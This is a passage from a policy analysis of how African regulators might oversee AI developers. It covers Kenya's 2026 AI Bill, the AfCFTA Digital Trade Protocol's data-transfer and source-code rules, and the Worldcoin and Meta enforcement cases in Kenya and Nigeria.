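The bill would also make personal data the property of the person it describes, with companies and public bodies only as custodians. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect AI development and the reuse of data. A person who owned their chat messages might have a stronger objection to a developer training on them or a hospital lending them to a testing team. The effect on oversight would depend on what exceptions Ghana made for research.

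A 2024 Nigerian Senate bill would amend the country's data protection act to require social media companies to open physical offices in Nigeria. An office would give regulators somewhere to send demands and put staff, and perhaps assets, within reach of a court. It would not bring a model's weights or training records into the country. As described, the bill would cover Meta, which has both social networks and AI models, but not a developer that runs no social network.

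Civil society groups object that the requirement goes beyond the purpose of a data protection law. They have reason to be wary, since Nigeria's earlier efforts to control social media were mostly bans on national security grounds. Companies worry that staff they send to Nigeria could be prosecuted. Raji and colleagues cite an American executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whom Nigerian prosecutors charged with money laundering after he came to discuss compliance. The prosecutors later dropped the case against him, but a company deciding whether to post staff in Abuja would still take it into account.

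A second Nigerian bill, from 2025, would require application developers to register with the data protection commission, keep records of their processing and carry out an impact assessment every year. Yearly assessments suit AI products because a chatbot's supplier may replace the underlying model several times within a year. However, the duties would most burden Nigerian start-ups that build apps on foreign models. The final wording would determine whether foreign suppliers also count as "application developers". The Future of Privacy Forum found few updates on either bill.

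Kenya may tie registration with its data protection authority to its company law. After a 2023 parliamentary inquiry into WorldCoin, a project that collected sensitive personal data from Kenyans, reformers proposed that foreign companies prove they have registered with local bodies before they register with the authority. Companies would also have to disclose fully how they use and store the data they collect. The first proposal could leave the authority knowing less about some developers than before, because a developer that did not want a Kenyan branch could no longer register properly, even if it was willing to.

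### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill 4 of 2026, would go further than these reforms because it covers AI systems whether or not they process personal data. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), it would create an independent AI commissioner who could inspect premises, systems and records, require information from AI providers, summon witnesses and issue enforcement notices or fines. The commissioner would also audit systems after release and keep a public register of high-risk ones. allAfrica's *Kenya* adds that the commissioner would get access to records or data "upon notice", which would give a company some time to prepare.

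The commissioner would sort AI systems into four risk tiers. Deploying a system of unacceptable risk would be a crime unless regulations allowed it. The high-risk tier would cover systems used in critical sectors: health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The two lower tiers would cover moderate and negligible risks. Because the high-risk tier depends largely on sector, the same American model could be high-risk in a hospital and minimal-risk in a video game.

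Before deploying a high-risk system, its provider and deployer would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and take steps to reduce them. They would also have to make its decisions traceable and explainable. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), they would keep records of data inputs, training datasets, system outputs and performance metrics for at least five years. If a hospital learned in 2030 that its chatbot had been giving bad advice on a drug since 2027, an investigator could use these records to count the patients affected. But the records would also contain years of intimate conversations, which thieves or security agencies might want.

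A company that deploys a high-risk system without the required assessment might face a lighter penalty if it withholds the records that would prove it. The deployment could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings, roughly $40,000, or two years in prison. Obstructing the commissioner, which includes giving false information or failing to submit required reports, carries at most 1 million shillings or six months in prison.

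Kenya's AI bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. It had its first reading on April 2, 2026, and in August a parliamentary tracker listed it at the second reading stage, with no recorded vote (Mzalendo, 2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*). In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it as too harsh (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By December 4, a committee had recommended that the Senate shelve it in favour of a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The government was already preparing that policy when the bill was introduced, and the technology ministry was holding consultations (Orembo, 2026, *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*).

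### Who would enforce the bill, and against whom

Even if the committee had not objected, the bill would have left Kenya with several regulators for the same AI system. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi (Latif, 2026), points out that a bank's AI credit scoring already concerns the central bank and the data protection commissioner. The bill would add an AI commissioner as a third authority. The AI commissioner could delegate powers to another regulator, but the bill has no procedure for settling disputes between them. The data protection commissioner's office would get a seat on an advisory committee, but the financial regulators would not.

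The bill's sponsor says it is meant to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act (Nyarangi, 2026, *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*). This is a reasonable point, since a chatbot that gives farmers the wrong planting dates may process no personal data. But gaps in the law are a reason for new powers, which parliament could give to an existing office. CIPIT asks whether the data protection commissioner could take on the role.

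A more basic criticism is that the duties would fall on companies that lack the relevant records. Latif writes that a Kenyan bank using a foreign language model would have to meet all the high-risk duties, while the model's developer would have none. The bill defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. On its face, that could include OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT to Kenyans under its own name. But Latif argues that the definitions assume some presence in Kenya, and that the commissioner's powers to enter premises and demand records certainly do.

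The definition could also work against local firms. If a software company in Nairobi builds a hospital chatbot on an American model and sells it under its own brand, the company may itself be the provider. It would then owe the commissioner five years of records about training data it has never seen. A patient who asked ChatGPT a medical question instead would be using a service over which the commissioner had little power. If the bill made local products too expensive to offer, it might push patients toward the less supervised service.

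Putting duties on deployers is defensible because the hospital chooses the model, knows its patients and can switch the chatbot off. A legal duty also gives the hospital a reason to ask the supplier for documents before signing a contract. Asking works when the supplier wants to keep the buyer. A single Kenyan hospital will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, although the health ministry, buying for hundreds of hospitals, might negotiate better ones.

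Latif would instead extend the law to foreign developers because their systems have effects in Kenya. They would have to register, hand over technical documentation and submit to assessments of what they offer Kenyans. Kenya used the same principle in 2020 to tax foreign digital services. The tax is a better precedent for Kenya's right to make these demands than for its ability to enforce them, since a regulator can't estimate the contents of a missing test report the way a tax authority can estimate what a company owes from its sales. Latif concedes that Kenya alone lacks the market power that lets the European Union require companies to comply before they enter its market.

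A private lawsuit is another way to hold a supplier accountable. *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* (Monyango, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in California, alleging that its screening tool had unfairly rejected him. The Kenyan bill creates no comparable right to damages. Latif proposes one that would require the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to prove that it was not at fault. This might produce more evidence than an inspection, because a company that withheld its records would risk losing the case. But collecting damages would be as hard as collecting a fine.

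The Senate committee had nearly the opposite worry, that heavy fines, prison terms and constant paperwork would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi finds this concern reasonable, since many of these developers are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins. The law firm Bowmans similarly warns that the list of high-risk sectors could cover a very wide range of routine uses. The committee's complaint is compatible with Latif's, because the bill's burden falls mainly on the small firms that Kenya can reach rather than the large ones it can't. A later bill could address both complaints by limiting a deployer's duties to the records it has and seeking the rest from foreign developers.

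### A hospital chatbot built on an American model

Suppose a public hospital in Kisumu runs a chatbot on a model that an American company hosts. A patient describes chest pain and the chatbot suggests an antacid, but the patient is having a heart attack. The regulator wants to know whether the hospital's instructions or the model was at fault, and whether the hospital or the company had been warned. The table shows what the regulator could ask for under the Data Protection Act, which is in force, and under the AI bill, which is not.

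| Item | Who holds it | Data Protection Act | AI bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The hospital, if it keeps them; the developer may have a copy | Reaches the hospital's copy; reaches the developer's only on paper | Inspection of records; five-year duty to keep inputs and outputs |
| Impact assessment | The hospital | The regulator can ask for it | Wider assessment before launch, which the commissioner reviews for public bodies |
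| Training data | The developer | At most the personal data in it, and only on paper | Duty to keep records, but doubtful against a foreign developer |
| Weights | The developer | No specific power | Power to inspect systems, but doubtful against a foreign developer |
| Pre-release test results | The developer, which may publish some | No specific power | Power to require information, but doubtful against a foreign developer |

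The regulator could learn a lot from the first two items. The logs would show what the patient wrote and how the chatbot answered. Hospitals in Kenya already have to keep a local copy of their patient records, which might include the chats. The impact assessment might show that the hospital had intended the chatbot for booking appointments and never considered emergencies. In that case the regulator could find a serious failing without learning anything about the model, and order the hospital to stop using the chatbot for medical questions.

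If the hospital had done everything properly, the regulator would have to look at the model. The regulator could send the patient's message to the same version a few hundred times and count how often the answer missed the danger. This requires no access to the model beyond queries, but it does require the hospital's exact instructions, and the developer may have retired that version by then. A high failure rate would show that the model was unsafe for this use, but not whether the developer had seen the same failure before release.

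The pre-release test results would answer that question, and they are most worth pressing for. A report on medical tests might be a few dozen pages long, and a Kenyan doctor could read it in an afternoon. The model weights would be far less useful to a regulator that lacks the computers and specialists to study them, and the developer would guard them much more closely.

The developer would lose little by refusing. The Data Protection Act applies abroad, but it caps penalties at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to Raji and colleagues. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would therefore owe at most 5 million shillings.

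The regulator has two indirect routes to the developer's records. First, it could forbid the hospital to restart the chatbot until the hospital obtains the test results. The developer, which can ignore a direct demand from the regulator, would then have to supply the results to keep the hospital as a customer. It might still prefer to lose one hospital, and patients would lose the service in the meantime. Second, the regulator could read what other governments make developers publish. Latif notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. The regulator can read those summaries, but the act's fuller technical documentation goes to European authorities, and Kenya has no right to see it.

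## Continental trade rules on data location and source code

The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is an agreement to lower trade barriers between African countries. On February 18, 2024, the African Union's assembly of heads of state adopted the agreement's Digital Trade Protocol. The protocol limits how far states may restrict data transfers, require local servers or demand a company's source code, the human-readable text of its programs. It could remove some of the national rules that obstruct joint testing of AI models, but also narrow what a regulator may ask of a supplier.

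### Ratification

The protocol is not yet known to bind any state. It enters into force 30 days after the 22nd state deposits its ratification. Chitongo (2026) found in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* that the African Union's treaty register gave neither an entry-into-force date nor a list of ratifications on December 5, 2026.

Without such a list, there is no official count to compare with the 22, but the number is probably very low. In September 2026 the trade area's organizers were still seeking the first ratifications of its "key protocols" and looked to Ghana and Kenya for help, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026). If the Digital Trade Protocol is one of these, no country had ratified it by then. Two months earlier, a forum in Lagos had put faster ratification first among its eight calls to action, according to the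 AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). The main AfCFTA agreement, by contrast, had 49 ratifications in January 2026, according to Zhuwakinyu's *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (2026).

States would have five years after the protocol enters into force to align their national laws with it. Even if 22 states ratified it this month, they would have until January 2032.

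### Data transfers and local servers

The table gives the content of the three articles in the African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* that matter most for AI oversight.

| Article | General rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 20, data transfers | States must let data, including personal data, cross borders for digital trade | Legitimate public policy objectives; essential security interests |
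| 22, computing facilities | States may not make local servers a condition of doing digital trade | The same two |
| 24, source code | States may not demand source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software | Specific investigations, audits and court cases; public interests listed in an annex |

A state that relies on an exception to Article 20 or 22 of the AfCFTA digital protocol must not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade barrier or impose more restrictions than its objective requires. *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol* (Kugler, 2024) notes that the protocol has no general exceptions clause, which such agreements usually contain. It does have a separate article affirming each state's right to regulate.

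All three rules protect only a "person of a State Party", meaning a person or company from one ratifying state that does business in another and has substantial operations in a ratifying state. A Kenyan software firm could therefore use the protocol to challenge Zambia's rules but not Kenya's. It would also need its government's help, because the protocol's dispute procedure is for disputes between states.

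The protocol does not apply to government procurement or to information held by or for a state. A health ministry buying a chatbot could therefore insist on local servers or access to source code. But researchers could not use the transfer rules to obtain a public hospital's records.

In a 2024 article, Franziska Sucker read the protocol as generally requiring states to let companies send personal data out of Africa. That was reasonable at the time, because Article 20 names no destination. But the annex on data transfers, one of eight that the African Union adopted in February 2025, defines a cross-border transfer more narrowly, as one between ratifying states (AfCFTA Secretariat, *Compiled Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol*).

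Suppose that Kenya and Zambia have both ratified the protocol, and a private clinic in Lusaka uses a chatbot from a company in Nairobi. The protocol would generally require Zambia to let the clinic send its data to Nairobi. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own server in Nairobi, the data stays there. If the company forwards the messages to a model in the United States, the protocol does not protect that second transfer. The protocol would therefore help models that run in Africa more than the frontier models that run abroad.

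Patients' messages are also sensitive data, whose transfer states may restrict. But the annex requires a state to allow the transfer if the patient consents. This is less strict than Kenya's current rule for health data, which requires confirmed safeguards as well as consent. The recipient then needs further consent, from the patient or the data protection authority, before passing the messages to anyone else.

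Research teams might get less from the annex than companies, because it covers only transfers for digital trade, which the protocol defines as transactions in goods and services. If a clinic in Kigali paid a laboratory in Nairobi to test a chatbot, sending the laboratory the messages would probably be covered, but sharing a test set for free between two universities might not be. However, the annex directs states to promote open data standards that give African researchers access to non-personal data and some personal data. This provision would suit a set of invented prompts, but it does not oblige any hospital to contribute real ones.

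For ordinary personal data, the annex could replace many of the separate approvals that joint projects now need. States would not be allowed to restrict transfers to any other ratifying state whose data protection law meets the annex's standards. Abdulquadir argues that the protocol requires these laws to be compatible, not uniform.

Article 22 would not abolish national storage rules. A state could more easily defend a duty to keep a copy of health records at home than a ban on keeping any personal data abroad, because the duty is less restrictive. A Zambian hospital could not challenge Zambia's storage rule under Article 22, because the hospital is not from another ratifying state.

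### When a regulator may demand source code

Article 24 is meant to stop governments from making companies hand over their code as a condition of entering a market. A regulator or court can still require code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, audit, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". For example, a regulator could demand a company's code after its medical chatbot had harmed a patient, but not the code of every medical chatbot before its release. States may also require code for public interest reasons, and the source-code annex explains how.

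Suppose Kenya and Malawi have both ratified the protocol, and a company in Nairobi sells Malawian banks a tool for screening loan applications. A Malawian regulator suspects that the tool unfairly rejects women.

The regulator would first have to identify a public interest. The annex lists seven:

- public order and safety
- public morals
- human, animal or plant life or health
- essential security interests
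- the protection of critical infrastructure and access to it
- the prevention of deceptive and fraudulent practices
- the prevention of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination

The last interest on the list fits this case. The annex introduces the list with "including", so a regulator could also argue for an unlisted interest.

The regulator would then have to protect the code from unlawful access, respect intellectual property, avoid unreasonable harm to the company's interests and restrict trade no more than necessary. If the regulator could settle the question by running matched applications from men and women through the tool, the company could argue that demanding the code went too far.

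One safeguard in the annex could make it hard for regulators to get outside help. The annex defines a third party as anyone other than the code's owner, including other public authorities, and counts the acquisition of disclosed code by third parties as a dishonest commercial practice. On a strict reading, the Malawian regulator could not show the code to a university laboratory or to its Kenyan counterpart. On a more lenient reading, a contractor bound to secrecy might be allowed to see it, because the main duty concerns only "unlawful" access. The strict reading would hurt small regulators most, because they have the greatest need for outside experts.

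Once the company submits its code, the regulator has three months to tell the company its decision "concerning the request". The annex does not specify what remains to be decided at that point. The decision is presumably the outcome of the review, in which case three months is short for a complicated system. The annex sets no deadline for the company to submit its code, but it does give the company a right to a prompt and impartial appeal.

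### The cybersecurity condition

Article 5 of the annex also requires a regulator to protect the code against leaks and attacks and to show that it is competent to manage cybersecurity incidents. A regulator that does not meet both duties "shall be denied access".

The rule has a sensible purpose. Stolen code could help a competitor copy a product or a criminal find its weaknesses, so a company has good reason to worry about handing its code to an office with poor security.

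But Article 5 would also let a company lawfully refuse to hand over its code because the regulator had no security specialists. Without the article, that regulator could still demand the code and perhaps hire someone to examine it. A better-staffed regulator in another country could obtain the same code over the same complaint, so how well the law protected a borrower would depend partly on her regulator's budget. Abdulquadir distinguishes conflicts between laws from gaps in states' capacity to carry them out, but here a gap in capacity also limits the regulator's legal powers.

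Many states would start from a weak position. Kugler cites United Nations figures showing that 39 of 54 African countries had cybersecurity laws in 2024 and 12 had none. Having such a law is an imperfect sign of a regulator's competence, but a data protection authority in one of the 12 would probably struggle to pass the test.

The annex also doesn't make clear who would judge the regulator's competence. It leaves this to "any relevant authority mutually agreed to by both parties", without saying whether the parties are the two states or the regulator and the company. If the company has to agree, it could reject one assessor after another, since the annex sets no deadline and names no default assessor.

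It is also uncertain whether the condition applies to every investigation. Article 5 covers requests made under the annex's Article 3, which lists the public interests. Article 24 of the protocol separates those interests from specific investigations and audits with the word "or", and for all of them it requires only safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. A regulator conducting an audit could therefore argue that it need not prove its competence. The company could answer that the annex's stated purpose is to give effect to the whole of that paragraph of Article 24, and that an audit for discrimination pursues one of the listed interests anyway. The regulator seems to have the better argument from the wording, but the protocol is not in force, so no tribunal has been able to rule on the question.

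The same condition could apply to chat logs. The data-transfer annex lets a regulator require personal data from a company in another ratifying state for a specific investigation, and applies the source-code annex's safeguards, cybersecurity condition and procedures to such requests. The cross-reference mistakenly points to its own paragraph instead of the one on investigations, but the intention is fairly clear. A regulator that could not demonstrate its competence might therefore lose access to the chat logs as well as the code, and in a case of harmful medical advice the logs would usually be more useful.

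States could reduce the problem by sharing a secure review center, or by letting a national cybersecurity agency hold the code while the regulator's experts examine it. The strict reading of "third party" might hinder both arrangements. Inspecting the code at the company's office would lower the risk of a leak, but the condition might still apply because it covers "obtaining access" as well as receiving a copy.

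### Frontier developers and model weights

The interpretations below are based on the wording of the protocol and its annexes. Published legal commentary does not appear to have covered how these texts apply to frontier models.

An American or Chinese developer with no substantial operations in a ratifying state is probably not a "person of a State Party". In that case, Article 24 does not protect it, and the protocol would not stop Ghana from demanding its source code as a condition of sale. The protocol would therefore protect a start-up in Nairobi from foreign regulators but not the largest AI companies. To get the code, Ghana would still need a power under its own law and a way to make the developer comply.

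A developer might gain some protection by setting up an African subsidiary. The annex on rules of origin, which determines who qualifies for trade preferences, requires an "African-owned enterprise" to be more than 50% owned by people or companies from ratifying states. The definition of a "person of a State Party" has no such requirement. A Kenyan subsidiary with substantial operations could therefore qualify as such a person when doing business in Ghana, and might invoke Article 22 if Ghana insisted on local servers.

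A subsidiary that sells access to a model owned by its American parent would have more trouble invoking Article 24, which covers only software "owned by" the protected company. The parent could transfer ownership to the subsidiary, but would be unlikely to do so for a model it sells worldwide.

Separate trade deals could also extend protection to foreign developers. The protocol lets member states make preferential arrangements with outside countries if these do not undermine its objectives and other members can get the same advantages in return. Sucker worries that such deals could start a regulatory race to the bottom, and cites the trade talks between the United States and Kenya as an example of a deal that might have unintended consequences. A source-code clause in such a deal could give American developers protection that the protocol does not.

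Even for a protected developer, model weights probably do not count as source code. The annex defines source code as programmed instructions "written by a programmer, using a specific programming language". The software that trains and runs a model fits the plain wording of this definition because programmers write it. The weights do not, because the training process sets them and no one can read them as instructions.

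A developer could argue that the weights are an algorithm, because they determine the steps by which the model turns a question into an answer. The annex defines an algorithm as "a defined set of digital sequential procedures", which may be broad enough to cover them. But Article 24 protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and developers store weights separately from the code. A tribunal might still rely on the rule's purpose, rather than its wording, to extend it to weights, because they are at least as valuable as code and as damaging to lose.

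If weights are not source code, Article 24 would not prevent a government from requiring access to them before a model went on sale, and the annex's cybersecurity condition would not apply. Weights would then have weaker protection than source code, even though they are more sensitive. The drafters probably had ordinary software in mind.

Most investigations depend little on what counts as source code. Chat logs, training records, pre-release test results and the plain-language instructions that a company gives its chatbot are not source code on any reading. A regulator could demand them without triggering Article 24, although it would have to follow the separate personal data rules for the logs. It could also query the model as any customer can. In the Malawian case, the banks' decisions and repayment records would probably reveal more about discrimination than the source code would.

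### The criticism from 2024

Before the annexes existed, critics argued that the protocol would stop states from scrutinizing AI. Sucker warned that the ban on compulsory disclosure might limit states' ability to regulate AI and keep them from examining social media algorithms to protect children. AfriSIG's *Multistakeholder consultation on implementing the African Continental Free Trade Area* (2024), produced by officials, businesses and civil society groups at a school on internet governance in Addis Ababa, raised similar concerns about software in health care, finance and national security. Kugler adds that criticism grew after the United States, long a leading supporter of free data flows, withdrew its proposals on data and source code from World Trade Organization talks to keep its freedom to regulate.

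The broadest form of this criticism was mistaken when critics made it, because Article 24 of the protocol already allowed disclosure for specific investigations and audits. AfriSIG wanted states to be able to require source code for narrow purposes such as cybersecurity audits, under strict confidentiality, and the article already permitted much of this.

The public interest reasons were undefined, as the critics said, but the annex has since listed them. Its entries on health, safety and discrimination cover most of the AI harms the critics described. AfriSIG also wanted "digital rights" to be a ground for disclosure. The annex does not mention digital rights, but its list is open-ended and might allow them.

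Part of the criticism still holds. A government that wanted to check the code of every high-risk AI product from another ratifying state before release would have trouble justifying this under Article 24, because it would have to show a public interest and explain why less intrusive tests were not enough. The cybersecurity condition adds an obstacle that critics could not have assessed in 2024. AfriSIG recommended regional training and technical help for regulators, and Article 5 makes that recommendation more urgent.

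### Is there a duty to test AI?

The annex on emerging and advanced technologies, which expressly includes AI, contains no explicit duty to test AI models. It applies to technologies that people and companies from ratifying states deploy and use in digital trade. This could include a Kenyan company that builds an American model into a product it sells in Uganda, even though the protocol does not cover the model's developer.

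The provisions most relevant to testing are mostly weak. States "shall endeavour" to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology for a limited period under a regulator's supervision. A state that tried and failed would probably not be in breach. If a state creates a sandbox, it must allow testing in real-world conditions. States "may", but need not, develop frameworks for monitoring and evaluating how technologies perform.

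The annex is firmer on safety standards. States "shall" adopt or maintain technical standards and regulations to ensure that companies use these technologies safely, responsibly and ethically. They must take a risk-based or other relevant approach, weigh potential harms against benefits, and update the rules as technology changes. A state would struggle to enforce a standard for medical chatbots without some test, but it could formally meet the duty by requiring companies to assess themselves.

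States must also cooperate by exchanging information and expertise and collaborating on research and training. They do not have to share test results, and the annex lets them withhold confidential information if disclosing it would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. Either a workshop for regulators or a joint evaluation of a frontier model in Swahili would probably satisfy the duty to cooperate.

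The duty to harmonize technical standards may be the most useful provision for oversight. If ratifying states agreed that a medical chatbot must recognize certain emergencies in its users' languages, each could impose the same test on the companies that sell such products. A firm in Nairobi would have to test its model or get evidence from the developer, even if the model came from abroad. The developer would have more reason to answer one request that applied across 22 countries than 22 different ones.

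## Enforcement cases against technology companies

Kenya and Nigeria have each spent years pursuing a foreign technology company over its use of personal data. The court records show what an African authority can get from a foreign supplier and how long it takes, although neither case concerned a frontier model.

### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, then gives them a digital identity and some cryptocurrency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and a separate company, Tools for Humanity, runs it from San Francisco and Berlin. In Kenya it offered tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50) for a scan. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the data protection commissioner argued before the High Court of Kenya that the consent form bundled several uses of the scans, including training AI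 models on iris images, so people could not accept one use and refuse another.

The company began collecting scans in 2021. *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024) reports that the commissioner's office learned of this in 2022, when the news site BuzzFeed approached it for a story. The table follows the case from there, drawing on the 2025 judgment, the regulator's final notice, and an earlier High Court of Kenya ruling, *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024).

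| Date | What the authorities did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2022 | The regulator asked for the legal basis and safeguards | Described its structure and plans on May 6; sent an impact assessment on June 17 |
| June 23, 2022 | The regulator told it to restrict processing | Paused Orb sign-ups but kept the app running; wrote on September 14 that it would go ahead |
| September 15, 2022 | The regulator registered its German arm | Sent a record of its data processing on November 10 |
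| May 30, 2023 | The regulator told it to stop collecting and prove consent | Disputed this on June 16; launched publicly in July |
| August 2023 | The interior ministry suspended the project; the High Court barred any use of the data | Faced questions from parliament |
| September 2023 | The regulator canceled its registrations | Said it had ceased operations in Kenya |
| January 25, 2024 | The High Court ordered it to preserve the data | |
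| May 5, 2025 | The High Court ordered it to erase the data within seven days | |
| January 20, 2026 | The regulator confirmed the deletion | |

The regulator obtained useful documents fairly quickly. The first substantive answer came 17 days after the regulator's first letter, and the impact assessment came six weeks after that. The regulator got the American company's certified income statement by refusing to complete the registration without one. In September 2023 the company's chief legal officer told the regulator that the iris codes were in the United States and the face and iris images were in Italy or South Africa.

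The regulator's orders worked less well. Justice Roselyne Aburili, who decided the 2025 case, called the company's email of September 14, 2022 "utter defiance" of the June order. But she described that order as lasting until 60 days had passed or the company had given a lawful basis. By September 14, 83 days had passed, so on that wording the company was free to resume. The 2024 ruling quotes the order as lasting until the later of the two, which would make the email a refusal to comply. The regulator still registered the company's German arm on September 15.

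In his 2024 ruling, Justice Kanyi Kimondo blamed the "laxity" of the commissioner's office and wrote that the certificate had become the basis for collecting the data. He found that by the time the office canceled the certificate, the data was beyond the office's reach.

The interior ministry finally stopped the scanning by shutting the project down and confiscating the Orbs, according to the Kenyan technology lecturer Walubengo. But Worldcoin's online services stayed available to Kenyans, according to IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services*. A parliamentary committee recommended blocking the internet addresses of Worldcoin's websites, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya*. A chatbot is more like Worldcoin's app than its Orb, because a ministry has no device to seize.

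The same committee worked much faster than the regulator or the courts, finishing on September 27, 2023, 37 days after Parliament announced it. It questioned three executives, including the chief executive, Alex Blania, and took evidence from officials, experts and Kenyans who had signed up. It found that the company had started operating before it applied for registration and had ignored orders to stop. Walubengo notes that the committee also faulted the government agencies. A committee can't fine anyone, but this one got senior foreign executives to answer questions, which few African data regulators have managed.

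The erasure order came from a lawsuit by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and four other organizations. The company objected that they should have complained to the regulator first. The judge answered that only people whose data is involved can use that procedure, and that the constitution lets organizations sue in the public interest. A rights group could therefore sue a chatbot's developer in Kenya without first finding a user who wanted to complain.

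Such a group might have more trouble serving the court papers. The judge dismissed Tools for Humanity's late objection that it had not been properly served abroad, because the company had agents in Kenya and a Nairobi law firm that had taken part in the case for months. A developer with neither agents nor lawyers in Kenya could raise that objection at the start.

More than eight months passed between the erasure order and the regulator's confirmation, although the deletion may have happened sooner. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator audited compliance before confirming the deletion, but not how it checked servers in other countries. The sentence it quotes from the regulator's notice refers to Tools for Humanity, but the company's lawyer had said that a separate body, the Worldcoin Foundation, held the images. The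 Katiba Institute accepts that the company complied fully.

The court ordered the company to erase the biometric data but did not mention any AI model the company had trained on it. Deleting a training image does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so the same order against a frontier developer would leave its model unchanged. The order might also destroy evidence, which is presumably why the regulator asked the court in 2023 to preserve the data that the company later had to erase.

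The Worldcoin case in Kenya took almost four years from the regulator's discovery to the confirmed deletion of the data. No one went to prison, and Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, reports that the public prosecutor closed the police inquiry with no further action months before the High Court found the collection illegal.

### Meta in Nigeria

Two Nigerian regulators brought separate cases against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) objected to a new WhatsApp privacy policy, and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission objected to behavioral advertising, which targets people according to what they do online.

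| | Consumer commission's case | Data commission's case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Order | July 2024 | February 2025 |
| Fine | $220 million | $32.8 million |
| Meta's response | Appealed to a tribunal | Went to the Federal High Court, then settled |
| Result | Tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 | Commission gave up the fine in October 2025 |

According to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024), the consumer commission opened a preliminary investigation in May 2021 and notified Meta the next month. The commission's press release on the tribunal ruling, FCCPC's *Violations* (2025), gives the start as 2020. The 2020 date is probably a mistake, because the same release gives the investigation's length as 38 months, and 38 months before July 2024 is May 2021.

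The data protection commission joined the investigation, and the two bodies reported their findings in the FCCPC's 63-page *Investigative Report* (2023). BusinessDay reports that the FCCPC acknowledged Meta had provided "some information" in response to document requests and summonses. Meta's staff and lawyers also met the investigators repeatedly, as late as April 2024. The FCCPC evidently obtained enough through the summonses to prove its case, though not necessarily everything it asked for.

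The final order listed five violations, including unauthorized transfer and sharing of personal data, worse treatment of Nigerians, and abuse of market dominance, according to JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations* (2024). TechCabal's *Meta will appeal $220 million FCCPC fine, disagrees with data privacy claims* (2024) reports that Meta disagreed and said it would appeal.

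The tribunal sided with the commission on nearly every issue and set aside only one of its orders. It also awarded $35,000 in investigation costs, which almost certainly did not cover 38 months of work by two agencies. 21st Century Chronicle reports that Meta had 60 days to pay the fine and had to stop sharing Nigerian users' information with third parties and return to its 2016 data-sharing policy. The commission published its statement before the payment deadline, so it does not establish whether Meta paid.

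The data commission's case began with a petition from a local group, the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative. The commission found that Meta had transferred data without authorization and failed to file mandatory audit reports, among other breaches. Besides the fine, it ordered Meta to conduct an impact assessment and to stop sending users' data abroad without prior approval, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). A regulator might want similar measures from an AI developer.

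The commission dropped most of those demands in a settlement with Meta, which the two signed on October 30, 2025, and a judge adopted on November 3. The terms were not public at the time, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute*. Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, later obtained certified copies, and its *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* reports that the commission agreed to forgo the whole fine. The settlement also dropped most of the specific directives, according to Tech Labari's *Nigeria Fined Meta $32 Million For Privacy Violations*.

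PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* conflicts with this account by implying that Meta paid. But it also reports that the commission set aside its final orders, which were the basis of the fine, in return for Meta's commitments to protect users' rights. Premium Times is therefore more likely to be right. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told the newspaper that setting the orders aside left Meta's commitments "with little additional force".

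Meta had threatened to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria after losing an appeal over fines totaling $290 million, according to People of Color in Tech. That total seems to include a third regulator's penalty. More than 50 million Nigerians use WhatsApp, the German broadcaster DW reports. Meta would not want to lose that market, but a government would also find it hard to explain the loss to so many people. It is not known whether the threat influenced the settlement.

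The tribunal upheld the fine based on Nigeria's competition and consumer law, while the fine based on its Data Protection Act no longer stands. Two cases are too few to prove that consumer law is the stronger tool. Still, the tribunal confirmed that the consumer commission may act on privacy matters even in industries that other bodies regulate. A misleading or unsafe chatbot could also fall under consumer law even if it processes no personal data.

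### Smaller cases

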